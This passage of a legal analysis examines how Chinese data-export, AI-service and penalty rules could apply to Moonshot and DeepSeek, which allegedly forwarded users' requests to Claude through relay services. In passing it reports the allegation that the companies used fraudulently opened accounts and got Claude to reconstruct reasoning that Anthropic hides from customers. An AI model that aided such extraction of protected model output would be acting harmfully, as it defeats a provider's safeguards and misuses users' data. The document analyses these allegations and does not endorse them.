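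It is less certain whether Moonshot needed a security assessment. One would be required if it exported sensitive information on at least 10,000 people, which a single file, such as a hospital's patient list, can contain. The Chengdu surveillance archive might come close to that number if the CAC treated each recognisable face as biometric information. If the archive or any other file was important data, that file alone was enough to require an assessment, though it is disputed whether the authorities must first have identified the data as important.

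Requests also do not always concern only their authors. A request to translate a menu may contain no personal information, while a spreadsheet of customers may identify thousands of people who have never used Kimi. Some requests should not be counted at all. 段志超 and colleagues note in a 2024 commentary on the provisions that companies leave out exempt exports before comparing their totals with the thresholds. This exclusion might cover personal information that foreign users sent to China and that Moonshot merely passed on.

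DeepSeek's case needs a different calculation because it allegedly selected developers with coding tools. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests were forwarded. As an illustration, if a tenth of the 12.1 million exchanges Anthropic observed came from users, and each developer sent 200 requests, about 6,000 developers would have been involved. The developers alone would fall far below 100,000, but their tools also sent files, and the people named in those files could easily outnumber them.

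Much of DeepSeek's traffic came from businesses, so the count also depends on who was the handler. If each business customer was the handler for its own data, each would have a separate total, and many would stay below the thresholds. If DeepSeek became the handler by secretly forwarding the data without permission, the people in all its customers' data would count towards one total. The forwarding would also break DeepSeek's agreements with those customers.

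### Was it necessary to send the data abroad?

Article 5 of the 2024 provisions exempts an export from all three procedures if the company really needs to send personal information abroad to conclude or perform a contract with the person concerned. This exemption would help Moonshot far more than the one for small exports, because it has no limit on the number of people and covers sensitive information. It does not cover important data.

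In its October 2025 answers, the CAC said the exemption has two conditions, according to Arnold & Porter. The person must be a party to the contract, and performing it must require sending the information abroad. The provisions list examples such as cross-border shopping, payments, hotel bookings and visa applications. The CAC says the list is not exhaustive, so an AI service could qualify in principle, but the agency wants companies to read the exemptions narrowly.

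Most Kimi users with their own accounts would meet the first condition, but other people named in their requests would not. Even if the argument succeeded, the exemption would therefore not cover some of the data.

The second condition is harder for Moonshot to meet than the similar test for consent under Article 13 of the PIPL, because a company may need an outside supplier to perform a contract without needing one abroad. In each of the CAC's examples, the customer has asked for something that involves another country. A hotel in Bangkok needs the guest's name, and a foreign consulate needs the visa application. A question typed into Kimi has no such connection, since a Chinese model could have answered it on a server in China.

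Moonshot could again argue that it needed Claude for quality or capacity. But accepting that argument would exempt almost any outsourcing to a better foreign service, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow exemption. The CAC has also been strict with businesses that have a real foreign connection. Conventus Law describes a case in which the CAC told a Shanghai hotel company that it had not shown enough need for the proposed export.

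The provisions have two other exemptions based on necessity, for managing employees across borders and for protecting people in an emergency, but neither fits. A worker who asks Kimi to rewrite an organisation chart is not managing employees across borders. A user in a medical emergency needs a prompt answer, but the answer does not have to come from the United States.

### Could anybody have signed the papers?

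If Moonshot needed a standard contract, the obvious foreign recipient to sign it was Anthropic, which does not serve China. Anthropic would have had to sign a contract written by the Chinese regulator, accept that regulator's supervision, and give users in China rights against it, to help a competitor to which it had refused access. It almost certainly would not have agreed. This is an inference from the rules and Anthropic's policy. No authority has ruled on the point, and neither company is known to have asked.

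Moonshot might have signed the standard contract with the relay operator instead, since the operator received the data directly. But Moonshot would have had to disclose the onward transfer to Anthropic in the contract's appendix. The contract also requires a recipient that passes on personal information to have a written agreement with the next recipient that protects the information to Chinese standards. The relay's only agreement with Anthropic was the customer terms, which it had accepted under a false name. Moonshot would therefore have had to either describe a fraud in its filing or commit a further offence under the filing rules by giving a false account.

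The other procedures would have posed the same problem, because a secret arrangement with an anonymous reseller could hardly have passed their reviews. An application for a security assessment must include the intended contract with the foreign recipient, and the reviewers examine that recipient's ability to protect the data. A certification body checks where the data goes and visits the company.

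This does not mean the companies were excused. The PIPL makes a completed procedure a condition of export, so a company that cannot complete one has to keep the data in China. DLA Piper (2026) wrote in June that companies could no longer argue that the rules were unclear or the procedures unavailable. However, it was describing the system in general, in which thousands of exporters can find a willing recipient, not a company whose recipient refuses to deal with it.

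The missing signature would not have mattered if an exemption applied. Under the export rules, Moonshot needed no contract with Anthropic to forward the non-sensitive personal information of fewer than 100,000 people, or text containing no personal information or important data. It could also have tried to anonymise requests before forwarding them.

The lack of a willing recipient may affect how serious the CAC considers the breach. A company that forgot to file a contract it could easily have signed can correct that administrative mistake by filing late. If Moonshot and DeepSeek needed a procedure, they could not have fixed the breach this way, and their only remedy was to stop forwarding.

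### Duties that survive an exemption

An exempt company can skip the CAC's paperwork, but Article 10 of the 2024 provisions leaves its duties of notice, separate consent and impact assessment in place. The article only preserves duties that exist elsewhere, so it should not require consent where the PIPL waives it. The Guangzhou court found that the PIPL waived consent for information needed for a hotel booking. A company that is exempt only because its export is small has no such waiver, and must ask people before exporting their data if it relies on their consent.

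Exempt exporters also remain under the CAC's supervision. Article 11 requires them to act and report promptly if a security incident happens or may happen. Article 12 allows the CAC's local offices to demand corrections if an export of any size carries relatively high risks. A company that refuses to make them, or has an incident with serious consequences, faces legal liability.

An investigator may therefore do better to start with the impact assessment than with the number of users. To prove that Moonshot skipped the assessment, the investigator must show that it forwarded one request containing personal information and cannot produce the assessment report. Proving that Moonshot skipped a required standard contract or certification takes evidence that it exported the personal information of at least 100,000 people, or at least one request containing sensitive personal information.

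## What the rules on AI services add

Whether Moonshot or DeepSeek skipped an export procedure depends partly on how many people's data left China. The CAC could bring a case under the rules on AI services without knowing that number. The CAC and six other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 11 forbids AI companies from unlawfully passing users' inputs to others, even within China. The measures are also the basis for a filing system for public AI services, which a company would have bypassed if it secretly let Claude answer its customers.

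### What Article 11 protects

Article 11 requires the provider of an AI service to protect users' inputs and usage records. The provider may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep inputs or records that could identify a user, or unlawfully give users' inputs and records to others.

The limit on providing data to others applies to everything a user types or uploads, including source code and business plans that name nobody. It therefore helps the companies in Anthropic's examples, whose code and internal plans mostly fall outside the PIPL. The limit on keeping data applies only if the data could identify the user.

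Article 11 also sets no minimum number of people and does not require data to cross the border. If Moonshot gave a request to a relay operator in Shenzhen, the CAC could apply the article without tracing the request to Singapore.

| What the company passed on | Export procedure | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code with no personal information or important data, sent abroad secretly | None | Possible breach |
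| Non-sensitive personal information on 20,000 people, sent abroad secretly, with no other exports that year | None | Probable breach |
| A request handed to a relay operator inside China without the user's knowledge | None for that transfer | Same as for a transfer abroad |
| A request that the user chose to send to Claude from a menu of models | Depends on the data and the number of people | Probably no breach towards that user |

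The main uncertainty is the meaning of "unlawfully", which the measures do not define. On a narrow reading, a provider breaches Article 11 only if another rule already forbids the transfer. For personal information, that rule would usually be the PIPL's duties of notice and consent. For anonymous source code, the CAC could rely on Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to keep trade secrets and respect business ethics. On a broad reading, a provider breaches Article 11 by passing on any input without the user's agreement or some other legal ground.

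The drafting history somewhat favours the narrow reading. The CAC's April 2023 draft banned providers from giving users' inputs to others unless other laws allowed it, and the final text added "unlawfully". The authorities presumably wanted to leave room for ordinary suppliers, such as companies that rent out servers. A relay service of the kind Anthropic describes would hardly count as an ordinary supplier.

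Article 9 may also weaken the argument that an AI company only processes data on behalf of its business customers. It gives providers the responsibilities of a personal information handler when their services involve personal information, and Article 22 counts a company that offers its model through an API as a provider. The CAC could rely on both articles against DeepSeek, even if a hospital had bought the API access. But Article 9 applies "in accordance with law", and a departmental rule cannot change the PIPL's definition of a handler, so Article 9 would not settle whether DeepSeek is one.

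The measures contain no specific rule on sending users' inputs abroad. Article 11 partly fills this gap, because sending an input to a foreign company is also providing it to someone else. In *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径*, 宋延敏 (2026) considers China's legal framework for cross-border data flows in generative AI still incomplete.

The measures set no fines of their own. The April 2023 draft included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $13,920), but the authorities removed it from the final text (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 21 refers regulators to the penalties in higher laws. If those laws provide none, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

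### Business customers, foreign users and AI companions

The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the public there. The measures clearly cover the Kimi and DeepSeek apps.

The measures can still cover a service that is sold to businesses. DeepSeek's open platform accepts individuals as well as companies, so its API looks like a service to the public. If DeepSeek installed a model for one bank under a private contract, and only the bank's staff used it, the measures would probably not apply. An employer that opens an ordinary API account for its staff is a user, not a provider. Users can be organisations under the measures, so the employer could claim the protection of Article 11 for its documents.

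The measures as a whole concern services to the public in mainland China, which does not include a developer in Berlin. They would not cover a separate Moonshot service for foreign customers, although the PIPL might. If foreign and Chinese customers shared one service, the position is less clear, because the definition of a user does not mention location. Even then, foreign users probably could not rely on the measures, given their domestic scope. The police engineers and the user with the Chengdu footage have a stronger claim under the measures, provided they used the publicly available products.

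China has had separate measures on humanlike AI services since July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft defined these as services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication style, and interact emotionally with users. It barred providers from giving users' conversations to third parties without express consent, unless the law provided otherwise. It also required separate consent before a provider trained a model on those conversations. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than Article 11, because the CAC would only have to check whether the user had agreed.

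Under the draft's definition, those measures would not cover a general assistant that answers questions or writes code, even if its tone is friendly. They might cover a companion character inside the Kimi or DeepSeek app, but none of Anthropic's examples involves one. The measures also came too late to apply to any forwarding in May or June.

### Filing the model behind a service

Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment, file their algorithms with the authorities, and update the filing when something changes. This assessment concerns the AI service itself and is separate from the CAC's security assessment of data exports.

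Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, but in practice companies also file their models. *AI企业出海（二）* (刘, 段 and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies seeking investment, lists the two filings as separate compliance requirements. A company that builds an application on a model someone else has filed can use a simpler procedure, registration with the CAC's local office.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, supports filing and registration by describing how to test a service. According to CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), the company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement against the socialist system, discrimination, and the disclosure of trade secrets. An assessor puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at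 least 90 percent of its answers must be free of these risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

These results apply only to the model tested. If Moonshot tested Kimi but used Claude to answer customers, Kimi's scores would not measure the answers customers received. Filtering Claude's answers alone would not solve this, because the 90 percent requirement applies to a model's output before any filtering. The standard also requires a company to reassess its service after an important model update, and replacing the model with a competitor's is a bigger change than most updates.

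It is less clear whether any current rule expressly forbids using an unfiled model. An earlier technical document, TC260-003 of February 2024, barred companies from using unregistered third-party foundation models to serve the public, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The new standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is based on that document but does not repeat the ban among its requirements for training data, models and safety measures.

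DeepSeek and Moonshot could argue that the drafters dropped the ban deliberately. The CAC could answer that the ban still follows from its filing system, since an application can use the simpler registration only if it runs on a filed model. Neither document has the force of law. TC260-003 was guidance for companies assessing their own services, and the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. In an introductory note, CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts when companies in China compete fiercely and release models rapidly.

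### Claude's answers under another name

The CAC has a stronger argument if it compares the companies' filings with the models they served. Moonshot's public notice of its filings for Kimi lists only its own model and algorithm. If Claude was also answering customers, the filing may have been out of date, and Article 17 requires providers to update it. A short trial of Claude would be easier to excuse than permanent use.

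Probably no company has filed Claude for use in China, because Anthropic does not offer it there. Moonshot could hardly have filed it without Anthropic's help. A provider under inspection must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and how its algorithms work, and Moonshot would have almost none of this information for a model it accessed through a reseller.

The standard also requires companies to disclose which models they use. A chatbot provider must publish a summary of the models and algorithms behind the service in places users can easily see, such as the homepage and the service agreement. An API provider must put the same information in its technical documentation. The developers whose requests DeepSeek allegedly selected were probably using its API, so DeepSeek's technical documentation should have mentioned Claude.

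A Beijing company in DeepSeek's group helped draft the standard, so DeepSeek would find it awkward to claim that it did not know about this requirement. Moonshot is not listed among the drafters.

Article 9 also makes the provider responsible for the content its service produces. If Claude had given a Kimi user an answer that Chinese law prohibits, Moonshot could not have blamed Anthropic. Most of the requests in Anthropic's examples concern code and documents, so Claude's answers may have contained nothing prohibited. That would make the breach less serious in practice, but DeepSeek and Moonshot would still have bypassed the system for checking models in advance.

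The CAC could also act against the relay services. Under Article 20, if a foreign AI service provided to people in China breaks the rules, the CAC must tell the relevant organisations to take technical or other measures against it. These could include blocking a relay's servers, but that would do little about the companies' own conduct, so the CAC would still need the articles that apply to domestic providers.

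### Training on the forwarded exchanges

Each exchange that Moonshot or DeepSeek allegedly saved for training contains the user's request and Claude's answer. Article 7 requires companies to use data and foundation models from lawful sources in training, and to obtain consent for any personal information unless another legal ground applies.

The national standard recommends keeping records that users authorised the use of their inputs for training. An assessor checks these records for at least 10 percent of the user inputs in the training data, or for at least 1,000 items. Users must also have an easy way to refuse, for example an option reachable from the main screen in no more than four clicks. Moonshot offered an opt-out, but customers who left the setting on would not have known that another company had received their conversations.

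It is also doubtful whether Claude's answer is a lawful source, because the companies allegedly obtained it through fraudulent accounts. The standard forbids companies to collect training data that others have expressly placed off limits, such as data protected by technical restrictions. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from customers and gives them a coded reference to it instead. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

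The CAC may have little interest in protecting an American company's trade secrets, but it could use the same facts for a different purpose. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data to inspectors. A truthful explanation of the saved exchanges would reveal their source and the forwarding.

### The June 2026 warning about relay services

The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and counter-espionage agency, published a warning about relay services on its WeChat account on 8 June 2026. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026), names four risks:

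- Relay operators store what users send, sometimes without proper encryption, and some sell it to AI companies for training.
- Some operators pass off cheaper models as the premium ones that customers paid for.
- Some services contain backdoors, through which criminals can steal account keys and cloud credentials or monitor users' devices.
- Some operators send users' inputs to servers abroad without the required qualifications or security assessment, which may expose personal information, trade secrets and even state secrets.

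The ministry advised users to choose authorised platforms, mask sensitive data before sending it, change their credentials regularly, and report anyone using relay services to steal state secrets. The Chinese text addresses users in general, but The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post article, describes the advice as meant for local developers.

In its warning, the ministry described AI companies as the suppliers whose official services the relays bypass, and as possible buyers of users' conversations. It did not discuss an AI company that used a relay to answer its own customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek would have been customers of the relay and also responsible to the people whose requests they sent through it.

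The warning had no legal force of its own. 大河网's *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026), which carries state television's version, calls it an *anquan tishi*, or security tip. The ministry cited no articles of law, set no deadlines or penalties, and mentioned only one of the three export procedures, the security assessment. But the warning did show official concern, and MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interpreted it as a sign that Beijing was widening its scrutiny from AI developers to the services that connect them with users.

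The warning matters here mainly as evidence of what the companies knew. DeepSeek or Moonshot might say it treated a relay as an ordinary supplier and did not realise the operator might keep requests or send them abroad. That would be hard to believe after 8 June, because state media had reported both risks by then.

Anthropic's dates do not show how much of the forwarding came after the warning. Its totals, for May to July at Moonshot and for two weeks of July at DeepSeek, include traffic that may have had nothing to do with users, and the ten days of forwarding at Moonshot are undated. The CAC would need the companies' outgoing logs to find out whether either company stopped forwarding after 8 June, continued, or only began then. Continuing would suggest that the company knowingly accepted the risks.

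Even before June, an AI company had reasons to be suspicious of relay services. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab published research in May describing relay services that sold access to Claude openly on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram, at prices as low as a tenth of the official rate. Nobody has published what Moonshot or DeepSeek paid. Neither company needed a warning from the ministry to know it had to check a foreign recipient, because the PIPL already required an impact assessment.

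## How an investigation proceeds and what penalties it can bring

The CAC can question a company's staff, visit its offices and copy its records without a court order and before it decides whether anyone broke the law. To fine the company, it has to open a formal case, explain the penalty it intends to impose and let the company reply. Everything reported about DeepSeek and Moonshot fits the fact-finding stage.

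### From summons to decision

The CAC's current rules on enforcement procedure date from 1 June 2023, according to Chen (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. The older rules dealt with online content. DigiChina noted in 2022 that the draft of the new rules extended the CAC's procedures to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The Administrative Penalty Law, which binds all Chinese regulators, sets the general safeguards. A full case has six stages, but officials may inspect a company before summoning it, or never summon it at all.

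1. The regulator summons the company to a talk. Article 64 of the PIPL allows this when the regulator finds relatively large risks or a security incident. Article 44 of the DSL and Article 58 of the amended Cybersecurity Law give similar powers. The company must correct the problems, and under the PIPL the regulator can also make it hire a specialist auditor.
2. Officials gather evidence. In DigiChina's *Translation* of the PIPL, Article 63 lets them interview people, copy contracts and records, inspect premises and examine equipment. They may seal or confiscate equipment if there is evidence that somebody used it to break the law and the head of their department approves in writing.
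3. The regulator opens a formal case if it suspects a breach that deserves a penalty. It then normally has 90 days to decide.
4. The regulator tells the company what penalty it intends to impose, on what facts and under which law. The company may respond, and the regulator may not increase the penalty because it did so.
5. If the penalty is heavy, such as a large fine or an order to stop business, the company can ask for a hearing within five working days. Hearings are public unless they involve state secrets, trade secrets or private matters.
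6. The regulator decides whether to impose the penalty, drop the case or refer it to the police.

The company can ask for an administrative review within 60 days of the decision or sue, usually within six months. It normally has to comply in the meantime.

More than one CAC office could handle the case. *《网信部门行政执法程序规定(征求意见稿)》需关注的9个问题*, 王 and 赵's analysis of the 2022 draft, lists several places that give an office jurisdiction, including a company's main place of business and the place where it filed its service. If several offices qualify, the first to open a case normally keeps it. The likely office is in Beijing for Moonshot and in Zhejiang for DeepSeek. Only an office at provincial level or above can impose the PIPL's penalties for serious cases.

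### How far the reported investigation has gone

Officials interviewed employees as well as executives, according to Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). Under Article 64, officials talk with a company's legal representative or main person in charge, so interviews with ordinary employees look more like evidence-gathering under Article 63. The visits to the two companies' offices may have been on-site inspections, also under Article 63. No news article mentions copied records, confiscated equipment, a formal case or a notice of penalty.

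A regulator can summon a company just to find out whether there is a problem, so the summons to all seven companies that Stan mentions is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

The CAC could have an active case even though it had announced nothing by early December. Even if it had opened one on 10 September, the day Anthropic published its allegations, the 90 days would have run until 9 December. The regulator can also extend the period for complicated cases, according to Linklaters' *Cyberspace Administration of China enhances its enforcement power*, which describes the draft procedures. The CAC generally has two years from the end of the conduct to discover an offence, so it could still punish forwarding that stopped in July 2026 if it discovered it by July 2028.

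The Administrative Penalty Law requires regulators to publish penalty decisions that have a certain social impact, so they would presumably have to publish a fine on either company. If regulators only held a talk with the company and it promised to stop forwarding data, the public might never find out.

### What the penalties are

The table gives fines in yuan. CSET used a rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar in April 2026, which makes 1 million yuan about $147,000.

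| Provision and breach | Ordinary case | Serious case | Responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPL Article 66: unlawful handling of personal information | Warning, order to correct, confiscation of unlawful income, suspension or termination of the app; up to 1 million if the company refuses to correct | Up to 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover; suspension of business; loss of permits or business licence | 10,000–100,000; in serious cases 100,000–1 million and a possible temporary ban from senior posts |
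| DSL Article 45: failure to protect data, report incidents or assess risks to important data | Warning, order to correct, optional fine of 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million if the company refuses to correct or causes a large leak; suspension; loss of permits or licence | 10,000–100,000; in serious cases 50,000–200,000 |
| DSL Article 45: breach of the core-data rules that harms national sovereignty, security or development interests | No lower tier | 2 million–10 million; suspension; loss of permits or licence | No separate fine |
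| DSL Article 46: unlawful export of important data | Warning, order to correct, optional fine of 100,000–1 million | 1 million–10 million; suspension; loss of permits or licence | 10,000–100,000; in serious cases 100,000–1 million |
| Cybersecurity Law Article 61: failure to meet network-security duties | Warning, order to correct, optional fine of 10,000–50,000; 50,000–500,000 if the company refuses to correct or harm results | 500,000–2 million for severe consequences such as a large leak; 2 million–10 million for exceptionally severe ones | 10,000–100,000; in the two highest tiers 50,000–200,000 and 200,000–1 million |
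| Generative AI measures Article 21: breaches that higher laws do not punish | Warning, public criticism, order to correct | Suspension of the service | None |

Under the PIPL, a company that corrects an ordinary breach when told to pays no fine, although it can still lose its unlawful income. A company therefore risks a PIPL fine mainly if the CAC calls the case serious, a term the law does not define. The DSL is stricter because it allows a fine for exporting important data even if the company stops at once.

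The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new maximum fine of 10 million yuan, but it is of limited use against forwarding because Article 71 refers breaches of the law's personal-information rules to other laws, in practice the PIPL. Article 61 would apply if investigators found a separate security failure, such as missing network logs. The CAC might also describe the forwarding as a large leak, but it would first have to show that the company had neglected a security duty covered by Article 61.

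The police can also impose some of these penalties. In a note on its draft penalty scales, Beijing's police bureau lists Article 66 of the PIPL and Article 45 of the DSL among the provisions it enforces, but not Article 46 of the DSL, which covers exporting important data.

### Working out the maximum fine for Moonshot

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026, Fortune) cites a statement by Moonshot's financial adviser that the company's annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million. Five percent of $200 million is $10 million, or 68 million yuan at CSET's rate, which is more than the fixed maximum of 50 million yuan (about $7.4 million). Unlike the EU's data protection law, the PIPL does not specify which of the two maximums applies, but the CAC could presumably choose the higher one.

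Recurring revenue is only a stand-in for turnover. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying a recent month's subscription income by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than what customers paid over the previous year. It may also leave out one-off sales. For a decision in 2026, the previous year would be 2025, when Moonshot may have been much smaller. If its 2025 turnover was $100 million, for example, 5% would be 34 million yuan and the fixed maximum would be higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of 1 billion yuan, or about $147 million.

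A decision in 2027 would presumably use 2026 turnover, so a delay could raise the maximum fine. The PIPL does not specify whether turnover includes sales abroad. There is no comparable revenue figure for DeepSeek.

Even $10 million would be small for a company that, according to Gordon, raised $2 billion in May 2026. A suspension could cost far more. The maximum fine, 5% of annual revenue, equals about 18 days of revenue, so an order that stopped all of Moonshot's sales for a month would cost more than the fine. An order covering only the Kimi app in China would cost less. Gordon also reports that Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong and DeepSeek was considering Shanghai. Investors would want to know about a possible suspension, and a ban on a founder holding a senior post could disrupt either listing.

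### When one act breaks several laws

Article 29 of the Administrative Penalty Law forbids more than one fine for the same act. If the act breaks several laws that each provide for a fine, the regulator must apply the provision with the highest fine.

Suppose Moonshot forwarded a file containing both important data and personal information. In a serious case, the PIPL would determine the fine because its maximum of 50 million yuan or more exceeds the DSL's 10 million. If the case was not serious and Moonshot stopped when told to, the PIPL would not allow a fine, but the DSL would still allow one of up to 1 million yuan.

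The rule limits only fines, so the CAC could also confiscate unlawful income or suspend the service. It could fine the company again for a different act. Forwarding live requests and later sending saved conversations to Claude look like two acts, and lying to inspectors would be a third. Moonshot would argue that the first two were parts of one training project. The nearly 300,000 forwarded requests probably count as one continuing act, since treating each as a separate offence would make the maximum fines meaningless.

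### What would make the penalty heavier or lighter

The CAC issued rules in June 2025 on how its offices should choose a penalty within these ranges. MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025) lists five levels: no penalty, a reduced penalty, a lighter penalty, an ordinary penalty and a heavier penalty. Under Chinese law, a reduced penalty can fall below the statutory minimum, while a lighter one stays within the range.

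According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, the offices must weigh the nature and consequences of the breach, the company's fault and the effect on society. Cooperation and a minor first offence count in the company's favour, while repeat offences and serious harm to network security or personal data count against it. Higher offices supervise how local ones apply the rules.

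Several of Anthropic's allegations would support a heavier penalty. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek deliberately chose which users' requests to forward, that both companies used relays that opened accounts under false identities, and that some of the data came from the police and possibly the military. A company would be more at fault if it kept forwarding requests after the Ministry of State Security's warning on 8 June. In DeepSeek's favour, Anthropic has not published evidence that DeepSeek forwarded many people's requests.

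A company can also avoid a penalty by proving that it was not at fault. This defense may work for an isolated file of important data, but not for deliberate forwarding.

DeepSeek's record could also matter, because an earlier penalty for a similar breach could make the next one heavier. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* names DeepSeek among the companies involved in the first results of a CAC campaign, announced on 6 July 2026, but being involved in a campaign is not itself an offence.

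The Administrative Penalty Law requires a lighter or reduced penalty for a company that confesses to a breach the regulator did not know about. This gives other Chinese AI companies a reason to conduct the audits that Rahmoune reports. Moonshot and DeepSeek could no longer be the first to reveal the alleged forwarding, but they could still volunteer facts that Anthropic had no way to know, such as when it began and how many users it affected.

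### What the companies must do in the meantime

A company can stop an unlawful export before a decision is made, and waiting would increase its fault. Article 47 of the PIPL also requires it to delete personal information it handled illegally. If deletion is technically difficult, the company may store the information securely but not use it. This exception could apply to exchanges already used in training, since removing one person's information from a finished model is hard. During an investigation, however, deleting the original requests could destroy evidence and obstruct the inspectors. It is safer to stop using the material, restrict access to it and agree with the CAC on when to delete it.

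Article 57 requires a company to act immediately when personal information leaks or may have leaked, and to notify both the regulator and the people affected. The notice must cover:

- the kinds of information involved
- the cause and the possible harm
- what the company has done and what people can do to protect themselves
- how to contact the company

The company need not notify individuals if its measures effectively prevent harm, but the regulator can order it to notify them anyway. Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law similarly requires informing users and reporting to the authorities. Under the CAC's incident-reporting measures, in force since November 2025, a network operator must report a relatively major incident within four hours. A leak of more than 1 million people's personal information reaches that level.

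Moonshot might argue that these duties do not apply, because it sent the requests on purpose and a leak is normally an accident. This would be an odd defence, since Moonshot would have to admit a deliberate export. It also fails if a relay operator kept or sold copies without Moonshot's agreement.

### Compensation and criminal cases

Anyone can complain to the regulator, which must tell them the outcome. People who suffered harm can also sue. Under Article 69 of the PIPL, the company must pay compensation unless it proves it was not at fault. This burden of proof helps users who cannot see the company's internal records. The court bases the amount on the person's loss or the company's gain, and estimates it if neither is clear.

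A user would still have to show that the company forwarded their request and that this harmed them. Most users don't know whether the company forwarded their requests, and relay accounts hid their identities from Anthropic. A published CAC decision or Moonshot's logs would make a claim much easier to prove. Even with good evidence, a single user's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. A business that lost control of its source code has more reason to sue, though not under the PIPL if the code didn't identify anyone.

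Article 70 allows procurators, certain consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the CAC to bring a public-interest suit when a company has infringed the rights of many people. Individual users would not need to know that their own requests were among those forwarded.

If officials suspect a crime, they must refer the case to the police. 王 and 赵 explain that, under the 2022 draft procedures, the CAC would then suspend its own case. The most obvious offence is unlawfully providing citizens' personal information, under Article 253-1 of the Criminal Law. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven in especially serious cases.

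The thresholds for this offence are low. A 2017 interpretation by China's highest court and procuratorate sets them at 50 items for location records or the content of communications, 500 for information such as health records, and 5,000 for most other personal information. It halves them for anyone who obtained the information while providing a service. Moonshot's forwarded requests could easily have contained 2,500 items of ordinary personal information, which would meet the halved threshold. But prosecutors would have to prove that the people responsible acted intentionally, and the offence more closely fits a relay operator who sold conversations than an engineer who wanted a better answer for a customer.

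Other offences cover supplying trade secrets or state secrets to foreign organisations. Proving knowledge would again be the main difficulty for prosecutors, because an employee who set up automatic forwarding may never have seen the secret file. But Chinese law punishes negligent disclosure of state secrets in serious cases, so not knowing about a particular file might not be a complete defence.

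### Can China get the data back from Anthropic?

China could order DeepSeek and Moonshot to stop forwarding data, delete their own copies, and ask the relay operators and Anthropic to delete theirs. It could not force Anthropic to comply, because American courts generally do not enforce another country's administrative penalties.

Under Article 42 of the PIPL, the CAC can put a foreign organisation that harms Chinese citizens' information rights or national security on a public list and forbid companies to send it personal information. This would prevent future transfers but would not recover data already sent. Article 77 of the amended Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to freeze the assets of foreign organisations whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity and cause severe consequences. In practice, they could freeze only assets within China's reach. The CAC would also have to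 explain how Anthropic endangered China's cybersecurity by receiving requests that Chinese companies sent through fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic might delete some material voluntarily, but it has reasons to keep records of the accounts and requests as evidence of the fraud it alleges. It may already have shared some of them with American authorities. The CAC also could not verify a promise to delete everything. Copies kept by relay operators would be even harder to find, especially if the operators had sold them.

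Another problem arises if either company used the saved exchanges to train a model that it published, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Gordon describes Moonshot's K3, unveiled in July, as an open-weight model, which anybody can download. It is not known whether K3 was trained on any forwarded requests, or whether anyone could extract a user's information from it.

The authorities can do more to limit the damage inside China. Companies can replace exposed passwords and fix weaknesses in exposed code. The owners of the Chengdu sites can move cameras or change security routines, but people whose faces, movements or ID numbers left the country have no similar remedy.

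## What earlier cases suggest about the outcome

No Chinese regulator is known to have penalized an AI company for secretly passing its users' requests to a foreign competitor. When companies have illegally sent customer data abroad, regulators have mostly issued warnings or modest fines, the highest being 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). They were far harsher with the ride-hailing company Didi and the academic database CNKI, whose cases both began as national-security reviews. The allegations against DeepSeek and Moonshot raise legal issues similar to those in the export cases, but the kind of data involved is closer to that in the Didi and CNKI cases.

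| Case | What the authorities found | Legal basis | Published sanction | Time from opening to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didi, July 2022 | 16 violations, mostly excessive or secret collection of personal information | Cybersecurity Law, DSL, PIPL | 8.026 billion yuan; 1 million yuan each for two executives | Just over a year |
| CNKI, September 2023 | Collection of unnecessary information, or without consent, through 14 apps | Cybersecurity Law, PIPL | 50 million yuan; order to stop | About 14 months |
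| Dior's Shanghai company, September 2025 | Customer data sent to France without an export procedure or separate consent | PIPL | A penalty of unstated kind | About four months |
| A company in Guiyang, September 2025 | Irregular exports, with cloud synchronisation switched on | Cybersecurity Law, DSL | Warning; order to correct | Not published |
| A Shanghai hotel company, model case of January 2026 | Exports continued after the CAC had found them unnecessary | Export rules under the PIPL | Fine of unstated size; order to correct | Not published |
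| A Shanghai property manager, model case of January 2026 | Guests' financial and other data exported without any procedure | Export rules under the PIPL | Warning; order to correct | Not published |
| Ctrip, June 2026 | Breach of the security-assessment rules and illegal exports | PIPL | 10 million yuan; order to correct | Not published |

### Penalties for sending customer data abroad

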